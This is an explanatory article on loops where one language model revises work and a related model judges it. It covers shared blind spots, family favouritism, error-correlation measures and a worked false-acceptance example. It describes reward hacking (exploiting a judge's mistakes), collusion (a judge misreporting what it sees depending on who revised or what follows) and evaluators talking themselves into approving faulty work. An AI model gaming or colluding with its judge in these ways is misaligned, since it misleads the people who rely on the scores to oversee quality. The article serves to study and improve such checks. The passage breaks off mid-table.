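# When one AI model revises and a related model judges: shared blind spots, favouritism and collusion

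## What a revise-and-judge loop is, and how its score can mislead

A revise-and-judge loop uses large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to improve a piece of work. One model, the reviser, writes or changes the work. Another, the judge, scores or comments on it, and the reviser uses that feedback to make the next change. The loop stops when the judge accepts the work or after a set number of rounds. Developers run such loops on essays, research briefs, programs, websites and mathematical proofs, largely because a model's feedback costs far less than a human reviewer's.

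The reviser and the judge are often the same model under two sets of instructions, or two models from one developer. This is convenient, but it makes the score hard to interpret. A score that rises from draft to draft may mean that the work improved, but it may also mean that the reviser has shifted towards whatever this judge rewards, or has fixed only the faults this judge detects.

### One loop, round by round

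*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's Claude models, includes a complete run of a revise-and-judge loop. The task is to write a one-page brief on the economics of public electric-car fast-charging stations in the United States, covering seven topics. The judge uses a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks each as met or not met. The rubric is much stricter than the task. For example, the task specifies "named-operator economics", while the rubric requires the net profit or loss of a particular charging company, from its most recent annual or quarterly report, with a citation to the filing on the US securities regulator's website. The judge must also open every cited page, search for the quoted words and decide whether they support the claim.

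The judge uses the same model and tools as the reviser, but it starts each time with a fresh context window (the text a model can see at once). The window contains the rubric and gives access to the brief, but leaves out the reviser's reasoning. According to *Define outcomes*, Anthropic's reference page for the feature, this keeps the reviser's choices from influencing the judge.

The first draft met five of the seven criteria. It gave no figure for demand charges, the fees that utilities levy on peak power use, and it cited a news article for the operator EVgo's net loss. The judge sent both points back. The reviser added a price of $20 per kilowatt and replaced the article with a document from the regulator's site. The judge rejected that document because it was a press release that EVgo had attached to a filing, and the rubric ruled out press releases. In the third round, the reviser cited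 the company's accounts, and the judge passed the brief on all seven criteria and all six citations. The run took thirteen minutes.

It was probably a success for the most part, but going by the dates it was also a false acceptance, meaning that the judge passed work that an independent check would fail. The rubric asked for the operator's *most recent* report. The log is dated 6 May 2026, and the judge accepted EVgo's loss for 2024. Listed US companies have at most about three months after the end of the year to file their annual report, so the one for 2025 should have been available for weeks, and quarterly reports from 2025 for longer. The judge's feedback gave the figure's period in all three rounds, each time in 2024, but never addressed whether a later report existed.

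### Where the method comes from

Two papers shaped much of how critique-and-revise methods work today. In one of them, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used the method to make training data. They gave a model a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, then told it to criticise its answer using a written principle and rewrite the answer accordingly. The model did this four times per prompt in one running conversation, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen. The team trained a model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model picked the better of two answers, and the team used those choices for further training. They evaluated the resulting assistants by asking crowdworkers to compare them. They also reported scores from a preference model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, but warned that such scores become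 less trustworthy as they get higher.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no training. One model writes a draft, then gives feedback on it and rewrites it up to four times, with all the earlier drafts and feedback still in the prompt. The prompt asks for feedback that names a specific phrase and a concrete remedy. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or sooner if the model finds nothing left to fix. The second rule fails when the model misses its own errors. In mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of answers, though about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

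By 2026, revise-and-judge loops were ordinary engineering practice. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind agent for research mathematics that runs on the company's Gemini model. A generator produces a candidate proof, and a verifier then approves it, sends it to a reviser for small repairs, or sends the problem back to the generator to start again.

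### How closely the two models are related

"Same model" and "different model" are too coarse as labels. At least five arrangements occur:

- One model in one conversation. Reviser and judge have the same weights, the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour, and they also share everything written so far. Self-Refine works this way, as does the critique step in *Constitutional AI*.
- One model in a fresh conversation, as with the charging brief. This removes errors that came from the conversation and keeps errors that came from the weights.
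- Another size or version from the same family. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define a family by a common architecture and largely overlapping training data. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, suggest that either kind of overlap may give models a common "evaluation lens".
- A model that developers fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs. Li and colleagues call this inheritance. It can cross company lines: they note that many projects relied on GPT-4 both to write training data and to judge, so the judge was marking what amounted to its own pupils.
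- Unrelated models that behave alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare models by their answers and disregard their ancestry, and they find likeness across family lines.

The list runs roughly from closely related models to distantly related ones, but relatedness is only a proxy for how often the two models are wrong on the same questions. Goel and colleagues treat two models as independent when each is right on its own random subset of the questions, so that one model's failures don't help predict the other's. If two independent models are each wrong on 10% of the questions, both should be wrong on about 1% of them. Even when the judge comes from another company, the two models can share errors much more often than that.

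Anthropic's platform introduces its feedback to the reviser with the phrase "An independent grader found", and the grader is independent of the reviser's conversation. Dietz, writing about search and question-answering systems in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, sets a stricter condition for independence. She says the judge should not share a model family, prompts or training signals with the system it scores. Sharing a model family with the reviser is enough for the judge of the charging brief to fail that condition.

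### Five explanations for a rising score

The hoped-for explanation for a higher score is that the work improved by a standard that does not depend on the judge. For example, the second draft of the charging brief gave a price for demand charges, which the first draft had only called a wildcard. Any reader can confirm that the price is there and that the cited page supports it.

A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the reviser makes and the judge does not notice. It rarely raises a score by itself. The score rises because the reviser fixes the faults the judge can see and leaves the others in, or because a rewrite happens to replace a fault the judge can see with one it can't. The stale EVgo figure may be an example. A model whose training data thin out after a certain date may mistake an old year for the latest one, both when it writes and when it judges. Sometimes the cause is simpler.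 In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes one Claude agent building a browser-based music studio while another tested it. Claude cannot hear, so the feedback was less useful on musical taste.

Family preference is the credit a judge gives its own family's output beyond what the quality warrants; self-preference is the same thing for the judge's own output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates the two by never having a judge score its own text. A judge that ranks its own family first may be right, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", a stand-in for their true quality, and counts only the difference as bias. In a revise-and-judge loop, a constant bonus would raise every draft's score equally, so the score would not rise from one draft to the next. Preference makes the score rise only if each revision makes the text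 more typical of the family, as one would expect when a model rewrites a person's draft.

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. In the charging brief, for example, a reviser could have met the criterion on demand charges by pasting in a dollar figure from a place with quite different tariffs. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking in coding agents as gains on a proxy metric that bring no gain on the true objective. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can happen without training, because a reviser that keeps adjusting a text to a judge's comments is already optimising against an imperfect substitute for human readers. That paper applies the term to any significant divergence between the judge's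 scores and human ratings, which would also include blind spots and favouritism. The narrower definition is more useful for repairing a loop, because blind spots, favouritism and exploiting the judge's mistakes have different remedies.

Collusion differs from shared blind spots and favouritism because the judge misreports what it can see, and does so depending on who the reviser is or what the verdict will cause. Both conditions are necessary. A judge that never detected a fault is not colluding, even if its verdict is convenient. The Anthropic post describes early runs in which the evaluator found genuine faults, reasoned its way to treating them as minor and approved the work. That comes close to misreporting, but it is leniency rather than collusion unless the evaluator would have been stricter with a different reviser or with different consequences at stake.

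Only collusion involves anything like an intention. Blind spots, family preference, reward hacking and real improvement can all arise from ordinary training and feedback, without a plan in either model. They can also occur together. A single revision might correct a citation, leave an outdated year in place, rewrite a person's prose in the judge's own style and add a number that satisfies a criterion but is uninformative. The judge's single, higher score would not separate these effects.

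### What the score leaves open, and what an outside measure adds

A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Let *S* be the judge's score for a draft, *Q* its quality by some standard that does not depend on the judge, on the same scale, and *E* the judge's error, so that *S* = *Q* + *E*. From one draft to the next,

Δ*S* = Δ*Q* + Δ*E*.

The person who runs the loop observes only Δ*S*. A rise of two points is equally consistent with a draft that is two points better, a draft that is no better but that the judge overrates by two points more than before, and a draft that is one point worse with a judging error that has grown by three. Repeated scoring by the same judge averages out random variation but does not reduce systematic error. Asking the judge for reasons is of limited help, because they come from the model whose reliability is in doubt. *STRIVE* (2026), a study of how well models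 write and grade plausible statements, classes the judge's scores as self-evaluation where its feedback guided the revisions, and does not compare them directly with the other results.

A basic revise-and-judge loop lacks an outside measure, which is a check of quality that does not depend on the judge. This can be a program that tests whether a draft meets the requirement, or ratings by people who do not know which draft is which. For example, in OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* (2026), the same model reviews outdated programming tutorials, repairs them and judges the repairs, but a tutorial passes only if its code also runs. Running the code is an outside measure of whether the tutorial works, but the loop still relies on the judge's opinion of whether the tutorial teaches what it was meant to teach.

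Most outside measures are partial in this way, and it helps to ask who or what decides each criterion. In the charging brief, a short script could have checked whether a quotation appears word for word on the cited page, and the regulator's list of filings would have shown which report is the latest, but the run left both checks to the judge. The rubric can also introduce the problem. Nowicki and Bhat advise users who have no rubric to show Claude a good example and turn its analysis into criteria. This shortcut is sensible, but anything the model overlooks in the example may then be missing from the rubric, the draft and the verdict. Human ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one, and suspect that this narrowed the gaps between their models' harmlessness scores.

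An outside measure can also become less reliable with repeated use. OpenAI's loop passes each failed run back to the reviser. This is right for repair, but after several rounds the reviser may have fitted its work to those particular checks, so some checks have to stay out of the loop to test whether the work improved. Dietz extends the argument to whole fields of research. Developers can build panels of judges, varied prompts and similar safeguards into the systems under test, which makes the safeguards ineffective. Human judgment is harder to build in, so she asks for fresh human judgments of current systems in every round of evaluation.

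## Measure the errors that both models miss

A judge adds most to a loop when it is right on the items the reviser gets wrong. You can't tell how often that happens from the judge's overall accuracy or who developed it, so it is worth measuring. The basic method is to have both models separately answer a set of items with known answers, such as questions, factual claims or small tasks like those in the loop. Where both are wrong, the judge would probably have missed the reviser's error.

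### The joint error rate

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give two models the same list of claims and look at the false ones. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the reviser accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one, and define *E*₂ the same way for the judge. The error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate, which the paper calls false agreement (FA).

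The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − *p*₁*p*₂. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation ρ. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)). Rearranging,

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁))·√(*p*₂(1−*p*₂)).

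The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap we would expect if the two models' errors were independent. The rest is the extra overlap due to correlation between their errors. It depends on ρ and on the two square roots, which are small for models that are rarely wrong.

Suppose the reviser is wrong on 20% of items. The table shows what happens with four different judges.

| Judge's error rate | Error correlation ρ | Both wrong | Share of the reviser's errors that the judge also makes |
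|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 32% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint error by 1.6 percentage points. Halving the judge's error rate from 20% to 10% reduces it by more than twice as much. A related judge that is wrong 15% of the time does as well as a less related judge that is wrong 20% of the time, and a less related judge that is wrong 26% of the time does no better than a related judge that is wrong 20% of the time. For a judge with a 20% error rate to match the one with a 10% error rate, its correlation with the reviser would have to fall to about 0.15.

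This comparison holds ρ fixed, which may overstate the more accurate judge's advantage, since there is evidence that stronger models share more of their errors. The effect is limited, though, because the joint error rate can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates. The judge with a 10% error rate remains better than the less related one until its own correlation passes about 0.51.

FA leaves out correct work that the judge rejects, so a judge that rejects everything gets a perfect joint error rate of zero. Estimating FA for your own loop also takes many items. With 200 items and a true rate of 9.8%, chance can move the estimate by about four percentage points either way. Reliably telling 9.8% from 8.2% takes roughly 5,000 items for each pair of models, or fewer if both candidate judges answer the same items.

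### Why raw agreement misleads

Agreement alone doesn't show that two models share blind spots. Two independent models that are each wrong on 10% of questions match on 82% of them, nearly always because both are right.

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people, removes this effect. Let *A* be the share of items on which the models are both right or both wrong, and let *C* be the share that their accuracies alone would produce:

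*C* = acc₁·acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂)

*k* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

An error consistency (*k*) of 0 means that the overlap is what chance predicts, and 1 means that the models succeed and fail on exactly the same items. For two models with 80% accuracy, the agreement expected by chance (*C*) is 68%. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, they match on 79.5% of items, which gives *k* = 0.36. Error consistency equals ρ whenever the two error rates are equal. At ρ = 0.26 the models would still match on 76.3% of items, so raw agreement would fall by only 3.2 percentage points.

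Goel and colleagues point out two weaknesses. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match, although a judge that believes a different wrong answer may well notice that the reviser's is wrong. It also ignores confidence, so a model that gives an option 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%. Their own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the form (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*) but computes both parts from the probabilities that the models give to each option *o* of a multiple-choice question:

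*A* = the average over questions of Σ *q*₁(*o*)·*q*₂(*o*)

*C* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)·*m*.

Here *q*₁(*o*) and *q*₂(*o*) are the two models' probabilities for option *o*, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. The factor *m* is the average of 1/(number of options − 1), the chance that two wrong answers match if each model picks uniformly at random among the wrong options. If a developer doesn't release probabilities, one can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0.

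### Judges score similar models higher

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether similarity affects judging. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, choosing ones that also make sense without the options. They had 39 models answer each question twice, once with the options and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong from their own knowledge, without an answer key.

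The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Much of that could be legitimate, because a more accurate model should score higher and also tends to resemble a capable judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. Similarity therefore accounts for about 12% to 42% (the squares of those correlations) of the variation in score that accuracy leaves unexplained. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

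The study can't establish that similarity causes the higher scores. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that well. If similarity does raise scores, a shared blind spot would be enough to explain it, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as right. Favouritism towards familiar text is another possible cause, and isolating it requires a test that controls for quality.

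### What a shared developer or architecture adds

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied which features of two models predict shared mistakes. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The average was 60% on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% if models picked at random among the wrong options.

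On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, where the architectures are often secret, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on errors more often, by 13.5 points on HELM and 5.0 on Hugging Face. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

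Labels don't always reveal a close relationship. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong (about 22% of all questions). Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models. Anyone who paired them as reviser and judge because they came from different companies would have had almost no independent check on those questions.

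The team also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was often greatest for models from the judge's own developer. The underrating matters when a loop pairs a strong reviser with a cheap, less accurate judge. The judge can't credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong, so it may send good work back for revision.

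### Shared blind spots and hard questions

Some questions are hard for every model, so even unrelated models tend to fail on them together. The measures so far don't account for this. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they included difficulty, the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

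This result may not refute the earlier ones, because it depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues next analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished, because the method classed the questions that all of them failed as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other developers' models, some of which got those questions right. If every model tested fails a question, the results can't show whether the question is hard or the models share a blind spot. Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data can't settle which explanation is right.

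One way to address this is to use disagreement between people as the measure of an item's difficulty. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families classified the relation between the sentences in 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the correlation fell to 0.06. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. On about half of those items, the models answered "contradiction" where most people had not, which suggests a shared bias more than shared difficulty.

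An error that both models make passes just as easily whether the cause is a hard question or something particular to the pair, and FA counts it either way. The cause does affect the remedy. A different judge of similar strength can help only with errors particular to the pair. Questions that every available model gets wrong need a stronger judge or an outside measure.

### Another family lowers the correlation more than the errors

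Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces joint errors. They used 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers used five datasets, which covered simple factual statements, popular misconceptions, yes/no questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

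They measured each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. One was the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked if the claim is true. The other was a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict whether a claim is true from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The family comparison uses the probes, so it is only indirect evidence about judges that give written verdicts.

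With one type of probe, pairs of models from the same family had a higher average error correlation than pairs from different families (0.36 versus 0.26) and more joint errors (9.8% versus 8.9%). With the other type, same-family pairs again had a higher correlation (0.42 versus 0.35) but fewer joint errors (8.4% versus 8.9%). Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family membership predicts very little about any particular pair.

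The make-up of the sample explains part of this. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, the correlation with the first type of probe still fell from 0.36 within families to 0.30 across them, and joint errors again went from 9.8% to 8.9%, about what the formula predicts for such a small change in ρ. With the second type, joint errors stayed at 8.4%. When the team compared only models of similar size, which left 72 combinations, neither reduction in correlation was statistically significant.

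A second comparison in the paper also supports the case for accuracy. With the share of "true" verdicts held equal, joint errors fell from 13.3% for the models' own answers to 9.1% for the first type of probe. The coincidental part, *p*₁*p*₂, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%, so the probes were more often right but their errors were no more independent. Leniency had an even larger effect. At their normal threshold, the models answered "Yes" so readily that their joint error rate was 30.2%.

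Other studies from 2026 disagree about the size of the family effect. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of easier benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates and found no detectable difference between same-family pairs and others. A judge from another family is therefore a reasonable default only when it is about as accurate as one from the same family, and measuring the errors that the actual pair shares is better than relying on the default.

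### A check that needs no answer key

Most loops handle work that has no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check for this case that uses complementary claims, which are pairs in which exactly one claim is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false.

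Suppose two models each assess 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the joint error rate is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The check can count these 6 pairs without labels, which shows that the joint error rate is at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepted only the false claim. That model's answers are consistent, so the check doesn't count those pairs.

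When both models make this consistent error, the result looks the same as agreement on the truth. The paper proves that no statistic computed from unlabelled verdicts can distinguish the two without further assumptions, because swapping the "true" and "false" labels on a pair would leave every observation unchanged. The outdated EVgo figure in the charging brief may well be an error of this kind. One could ask both models whether the cited accounts are EVgo's latest, and then whether EVgo has published later ones. If their training data ended before the later accounts appeared, both might answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, which would be consistent but wrong.

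The share of joint errors that the check exposes depends heavily on the models. For the models' own answers, it was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, but mainly because the models said "Yes" too readily. Correcting for that lowered the range to 30% to 78%. Probes trained on both claims of each pair rarely contradicted themselves, and on one dataset the check exposed only 5% of their joint errors. So a low count of contradictions is weak evidence that the models share few errors. The guarantee also fails if a badly written pair contains two true claims.

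Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer another way to screen pairs without labels. They collect two models' responses to the same open-ended prompts and test how much better the texts compress together than apart, adjusting for length and character frequencies. Among 38 models, pairs whose texts had less structure in common tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The correlation between structural difference and shared errors was modest, averaging −0.22 after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. That may be enough to shortlist candidate judges, but not to estimate how many errors both models will miss.

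### From fixed questions to a reviser's text

Nearly all of these measurements come from models that answer fixed questions separately. By contrast, a judge in a revision loop reads what the reviser wrote, including whatever makes a wrong answer look right. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more in that setting, but they did not test this.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, counted how often pairs among 18 models failed together on biology and psychology questions, beyond what difficulty predicted, and gave more weight to failures on easy questions. Three judges then marked the models' answers to law and business questions. Where judge and model had shared more failures on easy questions, more of the answers the judge passed were wrong, with a rank correlation of 0.51. On mathematics problems,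 the correlation was 0.44. Plain error correlation had little predictive value (0.06 and 0.19, neither distinguishable from zero). Some of the association may reflect accuracy, since a judge will pass more wrong answers from a model that makes more of them. Still, it makes sense to check the easy questions first in a list of joint errors.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how fourteen judges assessed answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation from GPT-5.4 mini. On average, the judges rejected 42% of wrong answers that came alone, 30% of the same answers with an ordinary justification, and 29% with step-by-step reasoning. Once an explanation was added, they accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they themselves had called "definitely incorrect". They also rejected fewer correct answers, so the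 explanations mostly made them more lenient and didn't clearly change their ability to tell right from wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

Persuasive text raises *p*₂, the judge's error rate. If that rate rose from 20% to 30% at ρ = 0.36, joint errors would rise from 9.8% to 12.6%. Hiding the reviser's reasoning, as in the charging-brief run, removes only part of the problem, because the brief itself contains arguments for its figures. A better estimate comes from giving the judge a sample of the reviser's drafts that have already failed an outside measure, and counting how many the judge passes.

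The multiple-choice format may also hide shared failure. Chen put the same 79 science questions to a large pool of models with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right when given options, but every model missed the same 10 questions without them. Guessing explains part of the gap, since in a large pool at least one model will usually pick the right option by luck. But revisers seldom have a list of options to choose from.

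### Whether errors are still converging

The claim that models increasingly make the same mistakes comes largely from Goel and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This finding is about differences between stronger and weaker models, and the study didn't follow the field over time. The objection about question difficulty also applies to it.

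The evidence from 2026 shows how often models fail together more clearly than it shows whether that is changing. Chen's pool of 67 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. Newer and better models therefore still fail together, though later models may be able to solve many of the problems that defeated that pool in June.

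Studies of successive model releases measure conformity rather than error, and their results are weak. *The One-Word Census* (2026) covers 105 models and measures how unusual their one-word answers are. Later models within six developers' product lines gave more conventional answers, with a rank correlation of −0.27. Among models of a similar size class, the correlation was only −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) finds that newer models agree with one another more, but they also differ from older ones in scale and in whether their weights are public. Agreement did not rise across several releases from one developer within a few months.

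*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares the errors of four Claude and two Qwen models on prediction-market questions. For events before the models' training data ended, the average error correlation was 0.53 between Claude models and 0.32 between a Claude and a Qwen model. For later events, it rose to 0.75 and 0.53. Errors by models from different companies were thus as correlated on later events as errors by Claude models were on earlier ones. The paper attributes the rise to models all hedging towards typical outcomes when they lack the relevant information. A second model without access to fresh sources adds least when the loop writes about current facts, such as a company's latest accounts.

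## Test whether the judge is lenient towards its own family

A judge may rank its own family's work first because that work is better, so a test of family preference has to control for the quality of the work.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and preferred its own 52.3% of the time. Three models from other developers, whose combined votes served as the estimate of true quality, preferred the Qwen answers 54.5% of the time. By that standard, the Qwen judge slightly underrated its own answers, although the 52.3% alone looks like mild favouritism.

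### Compare judges on the same candidate

The remedy is to keep the work fixed and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* collected responses from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to 194 open-ended prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of families' responses to each prompt, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that judge family *j* gives candidate family *c*, where a win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. The paper splits this into four parts:

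*P*(*j*, *c*) = μ + *a*(*j*) + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*).

Here μ is the overall average, *a*(*j*) is the judge's general generosity and *b*(*c*) is the candidate's general strength. The interaction *g*(*j*, *c*) is the extra support that judge *j* gives candidate *c*. Family preference is the interaction when judge and candidate share a family, *g*(*f*, *f*). The *b* terms add up to zero, and so do the *g* terms for any one judge or candidate. Each comparison divides one point between two responses, so every judge gives ½ on average and *a*(*j*) drops out. If the judges gave ratings instead, some would be more generous than others, and *a*(*j*) would need estimating too.

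Family preference is better estimated by comparing judges on the same candidate than by comparing candidates under the same judge. The first estimate is the support a family gets from its own judge, minus the average it gets from the other three judges. The candidate's strength cancels, and because the *g* terms add up to zero, the result is 4/3 × *g*(*f*, *f*). The second estimate is the support a judge gives its own family, minus the average it gives the other three. Since the *b* terms also add up to zero, the other three families' strengths average −*b*(*f*)/3, and the result is 4/3 × [*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)], which mixes family preference with strength.

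The table shows both estimates in percentage points. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Candidate family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Right estimate (same candidate) | Wrong estimate (same judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

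The right estimate gives Qwen and Yi the same lift of 7.6 points. The average lift across the four families is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. The wrong estimate makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look impartial because it has a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the responses, and Qwen wrote the strongest responses and Yi the weakest.

### How firm the 6.7-point lift is

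The same-candidate estimate shows that judges' preferences differ by family, but not which judge is right. In the example from *Beyond the Surface*, the Llama judge preferred the Qwen answers 50.0% of the time. Comparing the two judges would give Qwen a 2.3-point lift, even though both underrated Qwen's answers relative to the reference standard. Deciding whether a lift is bias therefore requires an outside measure of quality.

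*Who Judges Matters* has human quality labels, though they are noisy. Two researchers labelled 400 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote them, and they agreed on 266. On the agreed pairs that the team could match to all four judges' verdicts, adding the human label to a regression changed the family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. So the quality differences that people noticed don't explain the family effect. Subtler differences still might, given how often the two raters disagreed.

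The judges were also very sensitive to the order of the responses. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Indecision alone can't produce rates above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred response with probability *p* each time will reverse itself with probability 2*p*(1−*p*), which is never more than ½. Gemma's rate is consistent with a judge that picks the first response about 88% of the time. The team counted a reversed pair as half a win for each side, which cancels the effect of position but also discards any family preference on that pair, so the lift may be an underestimate. Among pairs whose winner didn't change, the lift was 21.1 points, but those pairs are a selected sample, and some judges contributed far more of them than others.

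The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Removing the Qwen judge reduces the lift to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge leaves it between 7.1 and 9.1. The lift was positive in all 72 alternative analyses, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. An effect like this can change practical decisions. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different verdict from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of this difference comes from changing the panel at all, since dropping one family from a balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of verdicts.

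### Leniency on criteria that a program can check

Someone who runs a revise-and-judge loop usually worries more narrowly that the judge will pass work that should fail. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with criteria that a program can check. They used twelve models from five families, each as both writer and judge. One benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". From the other, LiveCodeBench, they took 177 programming problems and treated each of the 5,685 hidden tests as a criterion. The judge reads a model's program and decides whether it would pass the test, and running the program shows whether the judge was right.

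For judge *J* and writer *G*, let *F*(*J*, *G*) be the share of criteria *G* fails that *J* marks as met. This is the rate of false acceptance. The own-work ratio is

*F*(*J*, *J*) / the average of *F*(*J*, *G*) over all writers *G* outside *J*'s family.

The family ratio has the same denominator, but its numerator is the average over *J*'s relatives, leaving out *J* itself. A ratio of 1 means no special leniency. In this study, a family is a developer's product line, such as the three Gemma 3 models or Claude Haiku and Sonnet.

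| Judge | Own failures passed (code) | Unrelated models' failures passed (code) | Own-work ratio (code) | Family ratio (code) | Family ratio (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
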